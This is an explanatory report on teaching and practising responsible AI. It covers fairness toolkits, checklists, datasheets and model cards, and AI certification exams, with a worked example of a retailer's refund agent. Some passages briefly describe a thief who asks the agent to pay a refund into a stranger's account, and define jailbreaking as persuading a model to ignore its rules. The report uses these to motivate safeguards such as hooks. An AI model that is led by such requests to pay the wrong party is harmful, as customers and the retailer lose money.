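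A toolkit of this kind would give the retailer's team code for calculating the approval gap. It would also include a general instruction to consult customers with limited English, but no method for doing so, so the team would probably do the calculation and skip the consultation.

A library of fairness metrics can still be useful even if it doesn't teach engineers how to interview customers. IBM also acknowledges in the documentation for its AIF360 software toolkit that the metrics do not capture the full scope of fairness. The criticism is more convincing for toolkits that include instructions to consult people but no method for doing so.

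The researchers' larger worry concerns professional vision, an idea from the scholar Goodwin. Members of a profession learn shared ways of seeing events, which reflect the profession's interests. In one of Goodwin's examples, American police officers learn to see some people as "suspects" against whom they can use force. Tools contribute to this learning by making some things easy to notice and record. Wong and colleagues compare the problems that toolkits leave out to slow oil leaks, which companies may overlook because they are neither sudden nor spectacular.

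An engineer who learns about fairness from a metrics library learns to look for differences in a model's outputs. At the retailer, she would notice refused refunds. She would probably not notice customers who got confused by the agent and gave up before making a request, because they leave no approval or refusal to count. If her whole profession learns from similar tools, her colleagues may miss those customers too. It is plausible that tools could narrow attention this way, but Wong and colleagues studied the toolkits and their documentation, not engineers at work.

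### What happens when people use toolkits

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, come closer to testing the idea. They interviewed 30 machine-learning practitioners during a realistic task. Each explained aloud how they would investigate whether a model could predict which patients at a fictional hospital would be readmitted within 30 days. Twenty already knew one of two software toolkits, Fairlearn or AIF360. The other ten, who had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness, had a tutorial on one of the toolkits after the hospital task and then did a similar task for an insurance company.

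The tutorial seemed to help. In the first task, the ten newcomers did not think about fairness on their own. In the second, they discussed whether the model's outputs might be unfair, compared measures of fairness and considered ways to reduce unfairness. One said that a quick check might reveal something they hadn't thought of. A quick check also suits a busy engineer better than a long guide, which she may never open.

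But many participants used the toolkits uncritically. They calculated every available metric without considering what it meant, or declared a model satisfactory once it met a threshold they had picked arbitrarily. Six of the ten newcomers did this, compared with four of the nine participants with some experience of fairness work and two of the 11 with the most. Among the more experienced participants, 55% raised concerns about toolkits, including the danger of using them as a checkbox.

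Discussion with other people may explain part of this difference. All ten participants who had learned about fairness by talking with researchers or working in interdisciplinary teams chose metrics to suit the case. Half of those who had learned mainly from code looked at every metric without considering its meaning. The groups are small, and people who seek out such discussions may be more thoughtful to begin with. Still, the result fits many RAI educators' preference for live teaching.

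The study gives mixed support to the worry about professional vision. Some participants reduced fairness to whatever the toolkit measured, but Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that toolkits made people more or less likely to consider wider harms, such as a model's environmental impact, or to ask whether anyone should build it. An interview of an hour or two may be too short to detect an effect that would develop over years of work. The benefits are also uncertain, because no comparison group did both tasks without the tutorial. The interviewers' questions may have prompted some of the improvement, and one newcomer said the discussion had changed their perspective more than the toolkit had.

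### Fitting a general list to a particular product

Many toolkit designers tell users to adapt their material without explaining how. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt the fairness checklist to their own projects while thinking aloud. Three had used it before. Participants also drew storyboards of how the process had gone, or would go, in their teams.

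Adapting the checklist took a lot of work. Participants had to add rules for their field, such as those protecting patients' medical information, decide which items applied, and fit them into existing routines. One participant suggested attaching the items to the company's privacy review, because colleagues were already tired of reviews. This is practical, but fairness might then get attention only where it overlaps with privacy.

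Some items were hard to turn into tasks. One participant loved the prompt to consider who gains and who loses power from a system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" At the retailer, a help-desk worker may once have been able to refund a loyal customer a day after the deadline, and the agent may take that discretion away. The team could let staff override the agent and tell customers how to reach those staff. The prompt is useful because it can lead the team to this idea, but only if someone on the team knows how the help desk used to work.

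Participants generally expected product or project managers to adapt the list, but were unsure who should judge whether an item was complete or whether a product could go ahead. One wanted an adviser trained in responsible AI to approve the work. Another feared that people would do the checklist "as busywork" if a compliance officer required it. Both concerns are reasonable, since a team without an approver judges its own work, but an approver who isn't close to the work may see only the completed form.

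Participants thought the work of adapting the list would itself help colleagues learn about fairness and agree on what their project required. A data science manager whose team discusses its ethics checklist at the start of a project said the team could refer back to that conversation later, for example when someone asked why a model included race or gender. A company that buys a finished checklist to save time may lose this benefit. However, the findings rely on what people remembered or imagined, and the researchers did not watch teams adapt a list during a project.

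The fairness checklist is also harder to apply to generative AI, because it is written for teams that plan a system, choose its data and then build it. The retailer's team starts with a model that another company has already trained, so it can't answer most questions about the training data. Madaio and colleagues expect teams that use such models to do more of this adapting, because they must work out how general risks apply to their own products. A team whose agent can issue refunds would have to consider what the agent does as well as what it writes. The 2026 review of industry practice likewise found that tools still fit poorly with particular products and ways of working.

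### Evidence from surgery and aviation

Surgery provides the best-known case for checklists, and at least one prominent AI checklist drew on it. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced a checklist, and found that deaths and complications fell. If a short list can help skilled surgeons avoid mistakes, giving one to software engineers does not imply that they lack skill.

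Later evidence was less encouraging. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found no significant fall in deaths after hospitals across the province adopted checklists. The checklists may still have had an effect. Ontario's hospitals may have had less room to improve, and the eight-hospital study may have overstated the benefit, since other things can change between the before and after measurements. Staff at the eight hospitals, who were taking part in a study, may also have taken the list more seriously than staff who received it as part of a general policy.

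Other research makes this last explanation plausible. Madaio and colleagues (2020) cite a review which found that surgical checklists worked better when the people who would use them helped design and introduce them. Some surgeons at first refused to use checklists. Where checklists became established, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons were more likely to listen, which is close to what AI builders hoped for from a "big red button".

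Aviation had similar problems. After several airline crashes in the 1980s involving misused checklists, researchers found that pilots skipped or bundled items when they thought other checks covered the same thing. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. The researchers recommended that airlines adapt them and assign definite roles, such as having the co-pilot read out each item and the pilot confirm that it was done.

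These cases suggest that a checklist works best when its users accept it, it fits their routine and somebody confirms each step. The cases are less helpful on what to do when the right answer is unknown. A nurse can confirm a patient's identity in seconds, whereas the retailer's team could argue for a week about an acceptable gap in refund approvals. Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering offers a better comparison, because its checklists make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks. Little research has examined whether those checklists work. Direct evidence about AI is also limited, since only two of the 161 studies in the 2026 review used controlled experiments.

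The retailer could reasonably treat its items differently. A colleague can check whether the agent can pay out more than its limit and whether someone on duty knows how to switch it off, and tick those items off. But a named person with the authority to delay the launch needs to decide how large a gap in approvals is acceptable, in a meeting that includes someone from the help desk.

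## Documentation as evidence of safety

If the retailer's team accepts a four-point gap in refund approvals, it should write down why, or nobody will be able to question the decision a year later. Documenting such decisions has become a standard lesson in responsible AI, partly because it is easy to teach. An instructor can show learners a form and a good example, have them fill in the form for their own product, and check the result.

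Most of these forms derive from two 2018 proposals, the datasheet and the model card. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, adopted the model card and offers guidance and training materials on writing one, as Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) report in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, argue that AI curricula should cover documentation, and certification exams already include it. Regulation gave people another reason to learn it. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) matched items on a model card to requirements in a draft of the EU AI Act, such as describing a model's capabilities and limitations.

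### Datasheets and model cards

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The paper's questions cover seven stages of a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance.

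Suppose the retailer trains a model on 30,000 past refund decisions by its help-desk staff. A datasheet would include questions about why the dataset exists, who paid for it, whether it identifies groups of people, and whether those people knew about and consented to the collection. Later questions cover what nobody should use the data for and who will correct errors. An honest writer might have to admit that the retailer never told customers it would use their messages this way.

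Gebru and colleagues refined the questions over about a year, partly by trying them on product teams at two large technology companies. They reworded questions that people could answer with a yes or no. The teams also tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in their own section, so the researchers moved them into the relevant stages. A separate ethics module in a course may be just as easy to skip.

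A model card describes a trained model in one or two pages. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* because they were concerned that developers often learned of a model's errors only after it had harmed people. They wanted cards to include test results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups. One of their two sample cards, for a smile detector, reports that the detector often labelled older men as smiling when they were not, and warns against using it to judge emotions.

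### A model card for the retailer

Suppose the retailer calls its model RefundCheck and connects it to the help-desk agent. This short card uses the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed.

| Section | Entry for RefundCheck |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 2, May 2026. The retailer's data team adapted it from a vendor's language model. |
| Intended use | Judging refund requests for clothing under $100. Not for medicines, and not for accusing customers of fraud. |
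| Factors | Fluency in English; whether the customer typed or dictated the message. Age may matter, but the shop does not record it. |
| Metrics | Share of valid requests approved; share of invalid requests approved. |
| Evaluation data | 400 valid and 200 invalid requests from spring 2026. Two employees judged which were valid. |
| Training data | 30,000 past decisions by help-desk staff. The vendor does not disclose its own training data. |
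| Quantitative analyses | Valid requests approved: 95% for fluent customers, 91% for others, 75% for others who dictated. Invalid requests approved: 6%. |
| Ethical considerations | A wrong refusal costs the customer money. Past staff decisions may have been unfair. |
| Caveats and recommendations | The test included few dictated requests. Send these to an employee until a larger test is complete. |

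The 75% approval rate for dictated requests from customers with imperfect English is probably the most useful figure on the card. Of the 200 valid requests from these customers, 160 were typed and 40 dictated. RefundCheck approved 152 of the typed requests, or 95%, the same rate as for fluent customers, but only 30 of the dictated ones. It approved 38 of the 40 dictated requests from fluent customers. The whole four-point gap therefore comes from customers with imperfect English who dictated, perhaps because dictation software misheard some accents. A sample of 40 is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, but the retailer has good reason to send these requests to an employee in the meantime.

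Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the importance of considering race and gender in combination with a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, even though the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

Suppose a thief with a stolen password requests a refund for a coat that really did arrive damaged, and asks the agent to send the money to a different bank account. RefundCheck correctly classifies the request as valid, and the agent pays the thief. Everything on the card is true, but the fault lies in how the retailer connected the model to its payment system, and none of the nine sections has a prompt about that connection. A careful writer could mention the risk under caveats, but only if she had already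 thought of it. This omission matters more for agents than for the classifiers of 2018, which typically produced a label or score for something else to act on.

### What writers notice

Documentation could make a product safer in several ways. The writer may notice a problem while answering a question, a reader may learn of a problem in time to avoid it, and a reviewer may later use the document to hold someone accountable.

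Gebru and colleagues see documentation mainly as a way for dataset creators to reflect on their work. They recommend reading all the questions before collecting any data, while the plan is still easy to change.

*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 14 practitioners at a large technology company. The researchers also asked them to complete a 15-page form with 51 datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with. Some found the exercise thought-provoking, and one said it had made them think about their other datasets too.

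Participants did not connect the questions with responsible AI until an interviewer prompted them, sometimes more than once. Five gave some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. One objected to speculating about effects on people, arguing that anyone could abuse any data. Many gave very short answers, and one thought they could fill in the minimum "and still be okay".

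Participants' reluctance to write documentation is understandable, because the benefits often go to people other than the writer. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," said one, whose job was to ship products. Participants still saw practical benefits, such as helping new colleagues and preserving knowledge when somebody leaves. One team had started keeping its own datasheets after it ran into trouble with a model it had built on data of unknown origin.

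The exercise was harder than normal use because participants received every question at once. Gebru and colleagues advise teams to adapt the list and answer it in stages. Two of the five researchers had helped create datasheets, which makes their unflattering findings more credible.

Prompting data scientists to document a model as they develop it may help. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that prompts them to write and update a model card in their development notebook. In a lab study with 16 participants, those who had the tool considered ethical concerns more deliberately. The study doesn't show whether they would keep doing so after a year of prompts.

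The choice of questions on a documentation form also matters. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) examined papers in journals that publish datasets and found that authors best documented the items explicitly mentioned in the submission guidelines. AI builders probably also document best what their forms ask about. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few security questions to the datasheet. The people a system affects might suggest other questions, but *ABOUT ML* (2019), an early effort to consolidate documentation guidance, found no record of what they would like documentation to include.

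### What readers notice

The best evidence that documents can warn readers comes from an experiment in Boyd's *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020). Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers and students a fictional assignment from a chain of jewellery shops that wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. Participants also received 171 photographs as a sample of the training data. Boyd had deliberately chosen photographs mostly of white people and men, so a model trained on similar data might well make more mistakes with everyone else.

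Boyd randomly assigned 11 of 23 participants to receive a datasheet. All of them spent about 25 minutes planning their approach while thinking aloud, and nobody mentioned ethics to them beforehand. Seven of the 11 with a datasheet raised an ethical problem on their own, compared with four of the 12 without one.

The result is encouraging but far from conclusive. If the same 11 people would have raised a problem with or without datasheets, random assignment would still put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time.

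Participants' comments while reading provide further support. Four first raised an ethical problem while looking at the datasheet. One had joked about ignoring much of it, then read that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in the photographs and said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." Technical passages also helped. A passage about how the dataset's creators had selected the images led one participant to think about skin tones.

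Another participant was somewhat reassured that a datasheet existed, reasoning that somebody must already have raised the concerns. This participant then read it critically, but a busier engineer might not have.

Boyd wrote the datasheet, which admitted that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male. The experiment therefore tested a candid document, and the one-line answers that Heger and colleagues collected would probably have been less useful. Ten of the 11 participants opened the datasheet, which may also be unusual. One practitioner in the Heger study said that most colleagues glance at the team's documentation and then book a meeting to ask questions.

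Asking people directly about ethical or legal issues might work nearly as well as having them fill out a form. Boyd interviewed participants after the task and eventually asked them this question. By the end, 22 of the 23 had named at least one issue. A manager could ask the same question at a planning meeting, although the answers may be vaguer without any facts about the data.

### How complete the documents are

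Readers can benefit only from the information that writers include in documentation. Liang and colleagues examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111, or 43%, had a model card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
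|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had made the model, which they already knew, and much less often how well it worked or where it failed. The low averages are partly excusable because many models on the site may be experiments not intended for products. The omissions are harder to excuse among the most popular models, where 61 of the top 100 cards had no section on limitations.

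The sections that did exist often had little detail. Evaluation results tended to be averages over a whole test set, which would hide a problem like RefundCheck's with dictated requests. In the top 100 cards, about 89% of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as that the model is not intended for production. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but it doesn't help a reader see what could go wrong. Bhat and colleagues, who assessed cards by hand, also found little about how developers had collected data or what concrete steps they had taken on ethics. Hugging Face did not check the content of cards when developers published them.

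More recent figures look better in some respects. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% listed out-of-scope uses, and only about 20% dealt with interpretability, meaning how people can understand the way a model reaches its outputs. Documentation may have improved since 2022, but the two studies chose and scored their cards differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. In both studies, cards covered technical details far more often than some of the information a cautious buyer would want.

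Developers might write better model cards if doing so increased downloads. To test whether it does, Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each card, and compared downloads in the three weeks before and after. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while a comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group.

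The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This isn't very convincing, because they uploaded the batches only a week apart and the holiday fell within three weeks of both. The effect on downloads is therefore uncertain. More downloads would not show that people used the models more safely, though they would give developers a selfish reason to spend 40 minutes on a model card.

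### Documents written by software

Participants in the study by Heger and colleagues wanted documentation automated wherever possible, and some developers already have this automation. Of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found in model cards, 542 came from tools that build a model and write part of its card. Without these tools, hardly any cards would have mentioned carbon emissions.

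Language models can do more of the documentation work. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) explores this for datasets, covering social concerns such as bias and privacy as well as file formats. This automation could collect facts that developers have scattered across papers and web pages. But Gebru and colleagues say that nobody should automate the creation of a datasheet, because the writer would no longer have to reflect on the dataset.

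Their objection is stronger for the limitations section than for entries such as the number of records or the energy a training run consumed. Nobody learns much from typing in those figures, and software will make fewer mistakes. But a language model could write a fluent paragraph about RefundCheck's possible difficulties with accents, although nobody at the retailer had tested a dictated request. Readers can no longer safely take a detailed card as a sign that somebody spent time thinking about the model.

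### Scrutiny after the event

A document that changes nothing at first can still matter later. Suppose the retailer's managers ignore the recommendation on RefundCheck's card, and a year later customers complain that the agent keeps refusing their dictated requests. The card would show that the data team knew about the problem in May 2026 and had suggested a remedy. A regulator could ask who decided not to act. Without the card, the managers could say nobody had known, and the people who ran the test might have left. One practitioner told Heger and colleagues that when somebody leaves a team, their knowledge goes with them and nobody can audit what they did.

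This is a good argument for requiring documents even from teams that resent writing them. An empty section also helps, because a reviewer can ask why the team left it blank. But people who expect scrutiny have a reason to write less. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet may expose an organisation to legal risk, and one participant in the study by Heger and colleagues valued documentation partly as a way to stay out of trouble. A writer with that aim might replace the 75% figure with a sentence saying that performance may vary.

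People may also treat complete documentation as proof that a system is safe. *AI Data Development* (2025) proposes a scorecard that gives a datasheet a point for stating the dataset's purpose clearly, nothing for a vague statement, and minus one for omitting it. This can encourage clearer writing, but a dataset with a clearly stated, harmful purpose would earn the same point. A manager who sees only the total score could easily mistake it for a measure of safety.

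Datasheets and model cards were not intended as proof. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writer, and they also recommend outside audits and adversarial testing. A reviewer at the retailer could follow their advice by treating RefundCheck's card as a set of claims to check. The card would lead her to repeat the test with several hundred new dictated requests, but she would have to think for herself of logging in as a customer and asking the agent to pay a refund into a stranger's account.

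## What certification exams test

A reviewer who thinks to test the agent by asking it to pay a stranger is valuable, but managers can't easily tell in advance which of their staff would think of it. Certification exams give them some evidence. An outside organisation decides what people in a role should know, examines them on it under supervision, and certifies those who score above a fixed mark.

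### How an exam defines a profession

The IAPP's AIGP exam is for people who govern AI in any industry. It is based on a body of knowledge, a published list of what the exam covers. The IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) describes this list as the knowledge and skills a professional needs to guide the use of AI in a way that "mitigates risk and ensures safety and trust". The IAPP developed the list with the advisory board of its AI Governance Center. A blueprint sets the minimum and maximum number of questions on each area.

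Candidates answer 100 questions, of which 85 count towards the result, according to the IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* page. The other 15 are probably being tried out for future exams. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, also includes 15 unscored questions in its AI Practitioner exam and uses candidates' answers to decide which of them to score in future. If candidates who do well on the rest of the exam keep getting a trial question wrong, the question may be flawed.

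The people who write a certification's curriculum strongly influence what the profession becomes. Brenda Leong, a partner at the law firm BNH.ai, was executive editor of the AIGP curriculum. When the IAPP released the first version, Leong said that organisations were clearly giving privacy professionals the lead on AI, and that "they are as well positioned as anyone". The IAPP, as an association of privacy professionals, has an obvious interest in that view. Leong may be right, since privacy staff already know how to review a product against a law, but a board of fraud analysts and help-desk managers would probably have written a different curriculum.

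The list of exam topics also changes. In February 2025 the IAPP cut its domains, or main subject areas, from seven to four and merged overlapping topics, according to its *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*. Version 2.1, in force since 2 February 2026, covers AI laws beyond the EU AI Act and adds some examples. The EU softened its AI literacy duty five months later, so people who passed in the spring have to learn about that change on their own. The IAPP requires certificate holders to earn 20 continuing education credits a year, which should help.

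### What the IAPP expects people to know

The IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) divides the four domains into thirteen areas.

| Domain | Areas |
|---|---|
| Foundations of AI governance | What AI is and why it needs governance; an organisation's expectations; policies for the whole life of a system |
| Laws, standards and frameworks | Privacy law; other existing law; laws specific to AI; industry standards and tools |
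| Governing development | Design and building; data for training and testing; release, monitoring and maintenance |
| Governing deployment and use | Factors in the decision to deploy; assessing the system; governing its deployment and use |

The exam has 85 scored questions across thirteen areas, an average of six or seven per area. Four of the areas concern laws, standards and similar tools. This emphasis is understandable in a governance exam, and the retailer needs someone who knows which laws apply to automated refunds.

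The six areas on development and deployment are closest to a builder's work. One includes testing, another includes monitoring, and a third is about assessing a system. A fourth calls for judgement, because candidates must be able to evaluate the risks relevant to a decision to deploy. The other two, on designing a system and governing it in use, are broad enough to include almost anything.

None of the thirteen areas has a title that mentions red teaming, misalignment or switching a system off. The exam may still cover them, since the IAPP can ask about any of the more detailed topics under each title. Red teaming would fit under assessment, and a plan for switching off the retailer's agent would fit under deployment and use. But no exam can give people the authority to carry out such a plan. The retailer's head of sales may still overrule a certified manager who can list every reason to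 delay a launch.

### Questions with one right answer

All the questions on the AIGP exam are multiple choice, and some are about case studies. One of the IAPP's three published example questions is about the impact assessment, a structured written review of a system's possible benefits and harms. Candidates have to choose what the assessment is primarily meant to help people understand. The options are the return on investment, the potential benefits and harms, the computing power required and the components of the design.

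The correct answer is the benefits and harms. Many people could work this out without studying because the word "impact" suggests it and the other options are plainly about something else. The question does detect a real misunderstanding, since a project manager who treats the assessment as a business case will fill it with sales forecasts. But it can't show whether a candidate would notice that dictation software misheard some customers' accents.

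In a harder example, candidates choose the three metrics out of five that a team should track once a model is in use, with no credit for getting only two. A pure guess succeeds 10% of the time, compared with 25% for a question with four options. The natural answers are data quality, data drift, and measures of speed and computing load. Data drift means the information a system receives has become different from the information its developers used. If more of the retailer's customers start dictating their messages, a check for drift could give an early warning.

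These are sensible things to monitor, although none directly measures whether the agent refuses refunds unfairly. Three questions are too few to support conclusions about the whole exam. Training Camp's *How to Study for the AIGP* argues that the real exam tests whether candidates can read a scenario and pick the action that fits a person's role and the project's stage, and that reciting definitions is not enough. Training Camp sells preparation courses, so it benefits if candidates believe the exam takes practice, but the description is plausible for the case-study questions.

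Scenario questions are difficult to write because an examiner must be able to defend one answer as the best. An exam might describe RefundCheck, which approves 95% of valid requests from fluent customers but only 75% of valid requests dictated by customers with imperfect English. The candidate must choose whether to launch and monitor the results, send dictated requests to an employee, run a larger test, or postpone the launch. Each option can be defended, depending on how many employees are free, how much a refund matters to the customer and how soon a larger test could finish, so a candidate who lost a mark could reasonably dispute it.

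The examiner can repair the question by adding that the launch date is fixed and that company policy forbids automatic decisions wherever the approval gap exceeds five points. Sending dictated requests to an employee is then the only answer that meets both conditions, so a computer can mark it. The question still tests the useful skill of applying a rule to a case. But someone at the retailer had to make the harder decision to set the limit at five points, and the question now gives candidates that decision.

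### Seven questions on responsible AI

AWS's AI Practitioner exam shows how much of a general AI certificate may depend on responsible AI. It is a basic exam for people who use AI on AWS but don't necessarily build it. An earlier edition of the exam guide from AWS gives the share of scored questions in each domain:

| Domain | Share | Scored questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals of AI and machine learning | 20% | 10 |
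| Fundamentals of generative AI | 24% | 12 |
| Applications of foundation models | 28% | 14 |
| Guidelines for responsible AI | 14% | 7 |
| Security, compliance and governance | 14% | 7 |

CloudCertPrep's *Guidelines for Responsible AI Practice Questions*, which follows the April 2026 edition, also lists responsible AI at 14% of the exam, or about seven of the 50 scored questions.

AWS uses compensatory scoring. Candidates have to pass the exam as a whole but not any particular domain, so a good result in one can make up for a bad result in another. The pass mark is 700 on a scale from 100 to 1,000, but AWS does not say how many correct answers that takes. A score of 700 does not necessarily mean 70% of answers were correct, because AWS scales the scores to avoid disadvantaging people who get a slightly harder set of questions.

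Suppose one version of the exam requires 35 correct answers. A candidate who gets all seven responsible-AI questions wrong can still pass by answering 35 of the other 43 correctly, or 81%. If the candidate also misses all seven questions on security, compliance and governance, 35 of the remaining 36 answers must be right. A person could therefore pass while knowing nothing about responsible AI, but would have great difficulty passing while knowing nothing about either domain. Few candidates would score zero on a domain, because wrong answers carry no penalty and guessing on seven questions with four options each would produce one or two correct answers on average.

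A separate pass mark for responsible AI would not work well with only seven questions. If the mark were five out of seven, someone who knew the answers to 70% of all possible questions on the subject would fail about 35% of the time because of which questions came up. Someone who knew only 40% would pass about 10% of the time. AWS advises candidates to interpret their section results cautiously. A fair separate mark would need many more questions on responsible AI, which would mean a longer exam or fewer questions on everything else.

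The exam also covers more material relevant to safety than its domain titles suggest. The domain on foundation models includes jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to ignore its rules. The domain on AI fundamentals includes deciding when AI is the wrong tool, for example when a business needs a specific outcome and not a prediction, as with the retailer's return period. Abbott and colleagues warned in their guide to choosing courses that companies heavily invested in AI might leave this lesson out, so AWS deserves some credit for including it.

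The greater limitation is how little candidates have to do with their knowledge. In the same edition of the guide, the two domains on responsible AI and on security, compliance and governance contain 19 objectives. Eight begin with "understand", seven with "identify" and four with "describe". Six of the 19 use AWS products as examples. AWS says that implementing security protocols and developing governance policies are outside the exam's scope, which is reasonable for a credential meant for people with no more than six months' experience. But a manager at the retailer would be wrong to take the certificate as proof that someone could secure the agent.

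AWS offers other exams for more demanding roles. According to AWS, its AI Business Strategist credential tests business judgement, including how to apply governance to manage risk. The Generative AI Developer exam is for people with at least two years' experience building applications. Thirteen of the exam's 65 scored questions (20%) belong to a domain called "AI Safety, Security, and Governance". *Domain 3*, a set of unofficial study notes in Vietnamese, divides this domain into 15 skills, five of which concern controls on a model's inputs and outputs. The developer exam is much closer to the work of the retailer's engineers, although it too uses compensatory scoring.

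### Anthropic's two exams for architects

Solution architects decide how a model fits with a customer's software, data and staff. Anthropic certifies them at two levels, Foundations and Professional. It says Foundations proves that an architect can build with Claude, and Professional that they can "design and govern Claude solutions at enterprise scale". Candidates may take the Professional exam without having passed Foundations.

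Anthropic distributes the official guides to these exams through its academy for partner firms. Independent preparation sites also publish the domains and their weights. The weights below come from two of these sites, the *Claude Certified Architect — Foundations Certification Exam Guide* and Tutorials Dojo, which covers the Professional exam.

| Foundations | Professional |
|---|---|
| Agentic architecture and orchestration, 27% | Integration, 19% |
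| Claude Code configuration and workflows, 20% | Solution design and architecture, 17% |
| Prompt engineering and structured output, 20% | Evaluation, testing and optimization, 16% |
| Tool design and MCP integration, 18% | Governance, safety and risk management, 14% |
| Context management and reliability, 15% | Stakeholder communication and lifecycle management, 14% |
| | Claude models, prompting and context engineering, 13% |
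| | Developer productivity and operational enablement, 7% |

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. CloudThat's *Claude Certified Architect Foundations Exam Guide* gives the same weights for Foundations and describes 60 questions based on realistic scenarios.

No domain in the Foundations exam has "safety" in its title, but the exam covers safeguards. OraCore's *Claude Certified Architect — Foundations Study Guide* lists "workflow enforcement" and "hooks" in the largest domain. A hook is ordinary code that runs automatically at a set point in an agent's work, for example just before it uses a tool. The retailer could use one to check every refund before the agent pays it. The code would block any refund that is over the limit or going to a bank account other than the one that paid for the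 order, regardless of the model's output.

This would stop the thief with the stolen password, whom RefundCheck's model card did not help catch. An architect who has studied hooks may therefore protect customers better in this case than one who has studied only principles. But the architect still has to think of checking the bank account, and hooks don't help customers whose valid requests the agent refuses.

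The Professional exam tests safety as a separate subject. According to Educative's *What This Exam Tests*, the domain on governance, safety and risk covers guardrails, the ways language models fail, human review, bias, fairness and transparency. It also covers compliance with European privacy law, US health-data law and the US government's security rules for cloud services. According to *Claude Certified Architect*, a set of unofficial notes, the exam has 63 questions. If all are scored, the domain's 14% share is about nine questions, so some topics may get one question and others none.

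As with AWS, relevant material also appears elsewhere. The evaluation domain includes building tests, monitoring a system and working out whether a bad answer came from the prompt or the model. According to the unofficial notes, one of the three official sample questions concerns least privilege, the principle that a system should have only the permissions it needs. These details may soon be out of date, since Leanpub's *Architect the Solution*, another independent guide, says the exam changes on 7 December 2026.

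Anthropic sets an overall pass mark of 720 out of 1,000 and mentions no minimum for individual sections. Candidates receive a report showing the percentage they got right in each section, but their employers see only how many certifications the firm holds. As Anthropic argues, a customer can learn from the credential what a certified person was tested on, but not how well that person did in each section. A customer hiring a consultant could ask to see the report.

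### The case for certification

Certification gives people from different professions a shared vocabulary. If the retailer's lawyer and its engineer both understand "data drift" and "impact assessment", they can spend a meeting discussing the agent instead of defining terms. The IAPP intends the AIGP for data scientists, project managers and social scientists as well as compliance and legal staff, so the certification could be especially useful in a mixed team.

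A supervised exam also sets a minimum standard. Many courses certify anyone who watches the videos, whereas an exam shows that a particular person knew a certain amount on a certain day. Buyers benefit most, because they usually can't judge a consultant's knowledge themselves. Anthropic contrasts "validated capability" with attendance, and says that members of its Applied AI team helped design its exams so that they reflect real work. Its certificates last 12 months, compared with three years for the AWS AI Practitioner. The shorter period is sensible for a product that changes quickly, although the renewal test is unsupervised.

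Certification may give engineers some standing inside their firms. Practitioners who helped Madaio and colleagues design a fairness checklist said it was hard to raise concerns without looking like troublemakers. An engineer with a credential that the company paid for, and perhaps needs for its partner status, may find it easier to say that a launch should wait. This is a reasonable hope, but the credential could equally reward people who never object to anything.

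Exam outlines are often public, which is a less obvious advantage. Anyone can read the IAPP's thirteen areas and ask why red teaming is in none of their titles. Outsiders can rarely do this with a company's in-house training, which even Madaio and colleagues had trouble accessing.

Exam providers tend to make generous claims about what a pass shows. The IAPP says that AIGP holders have shown they can deploy AI in a way that reduces risk and "ensures safety and trust". A multiple-choice exam can provide good evidence that someone understands the material, but much weaker evidence that they can deploy AI. The IAPP also sells the exam, the training and the practice test, so it has a financial interest in the stronger claim.

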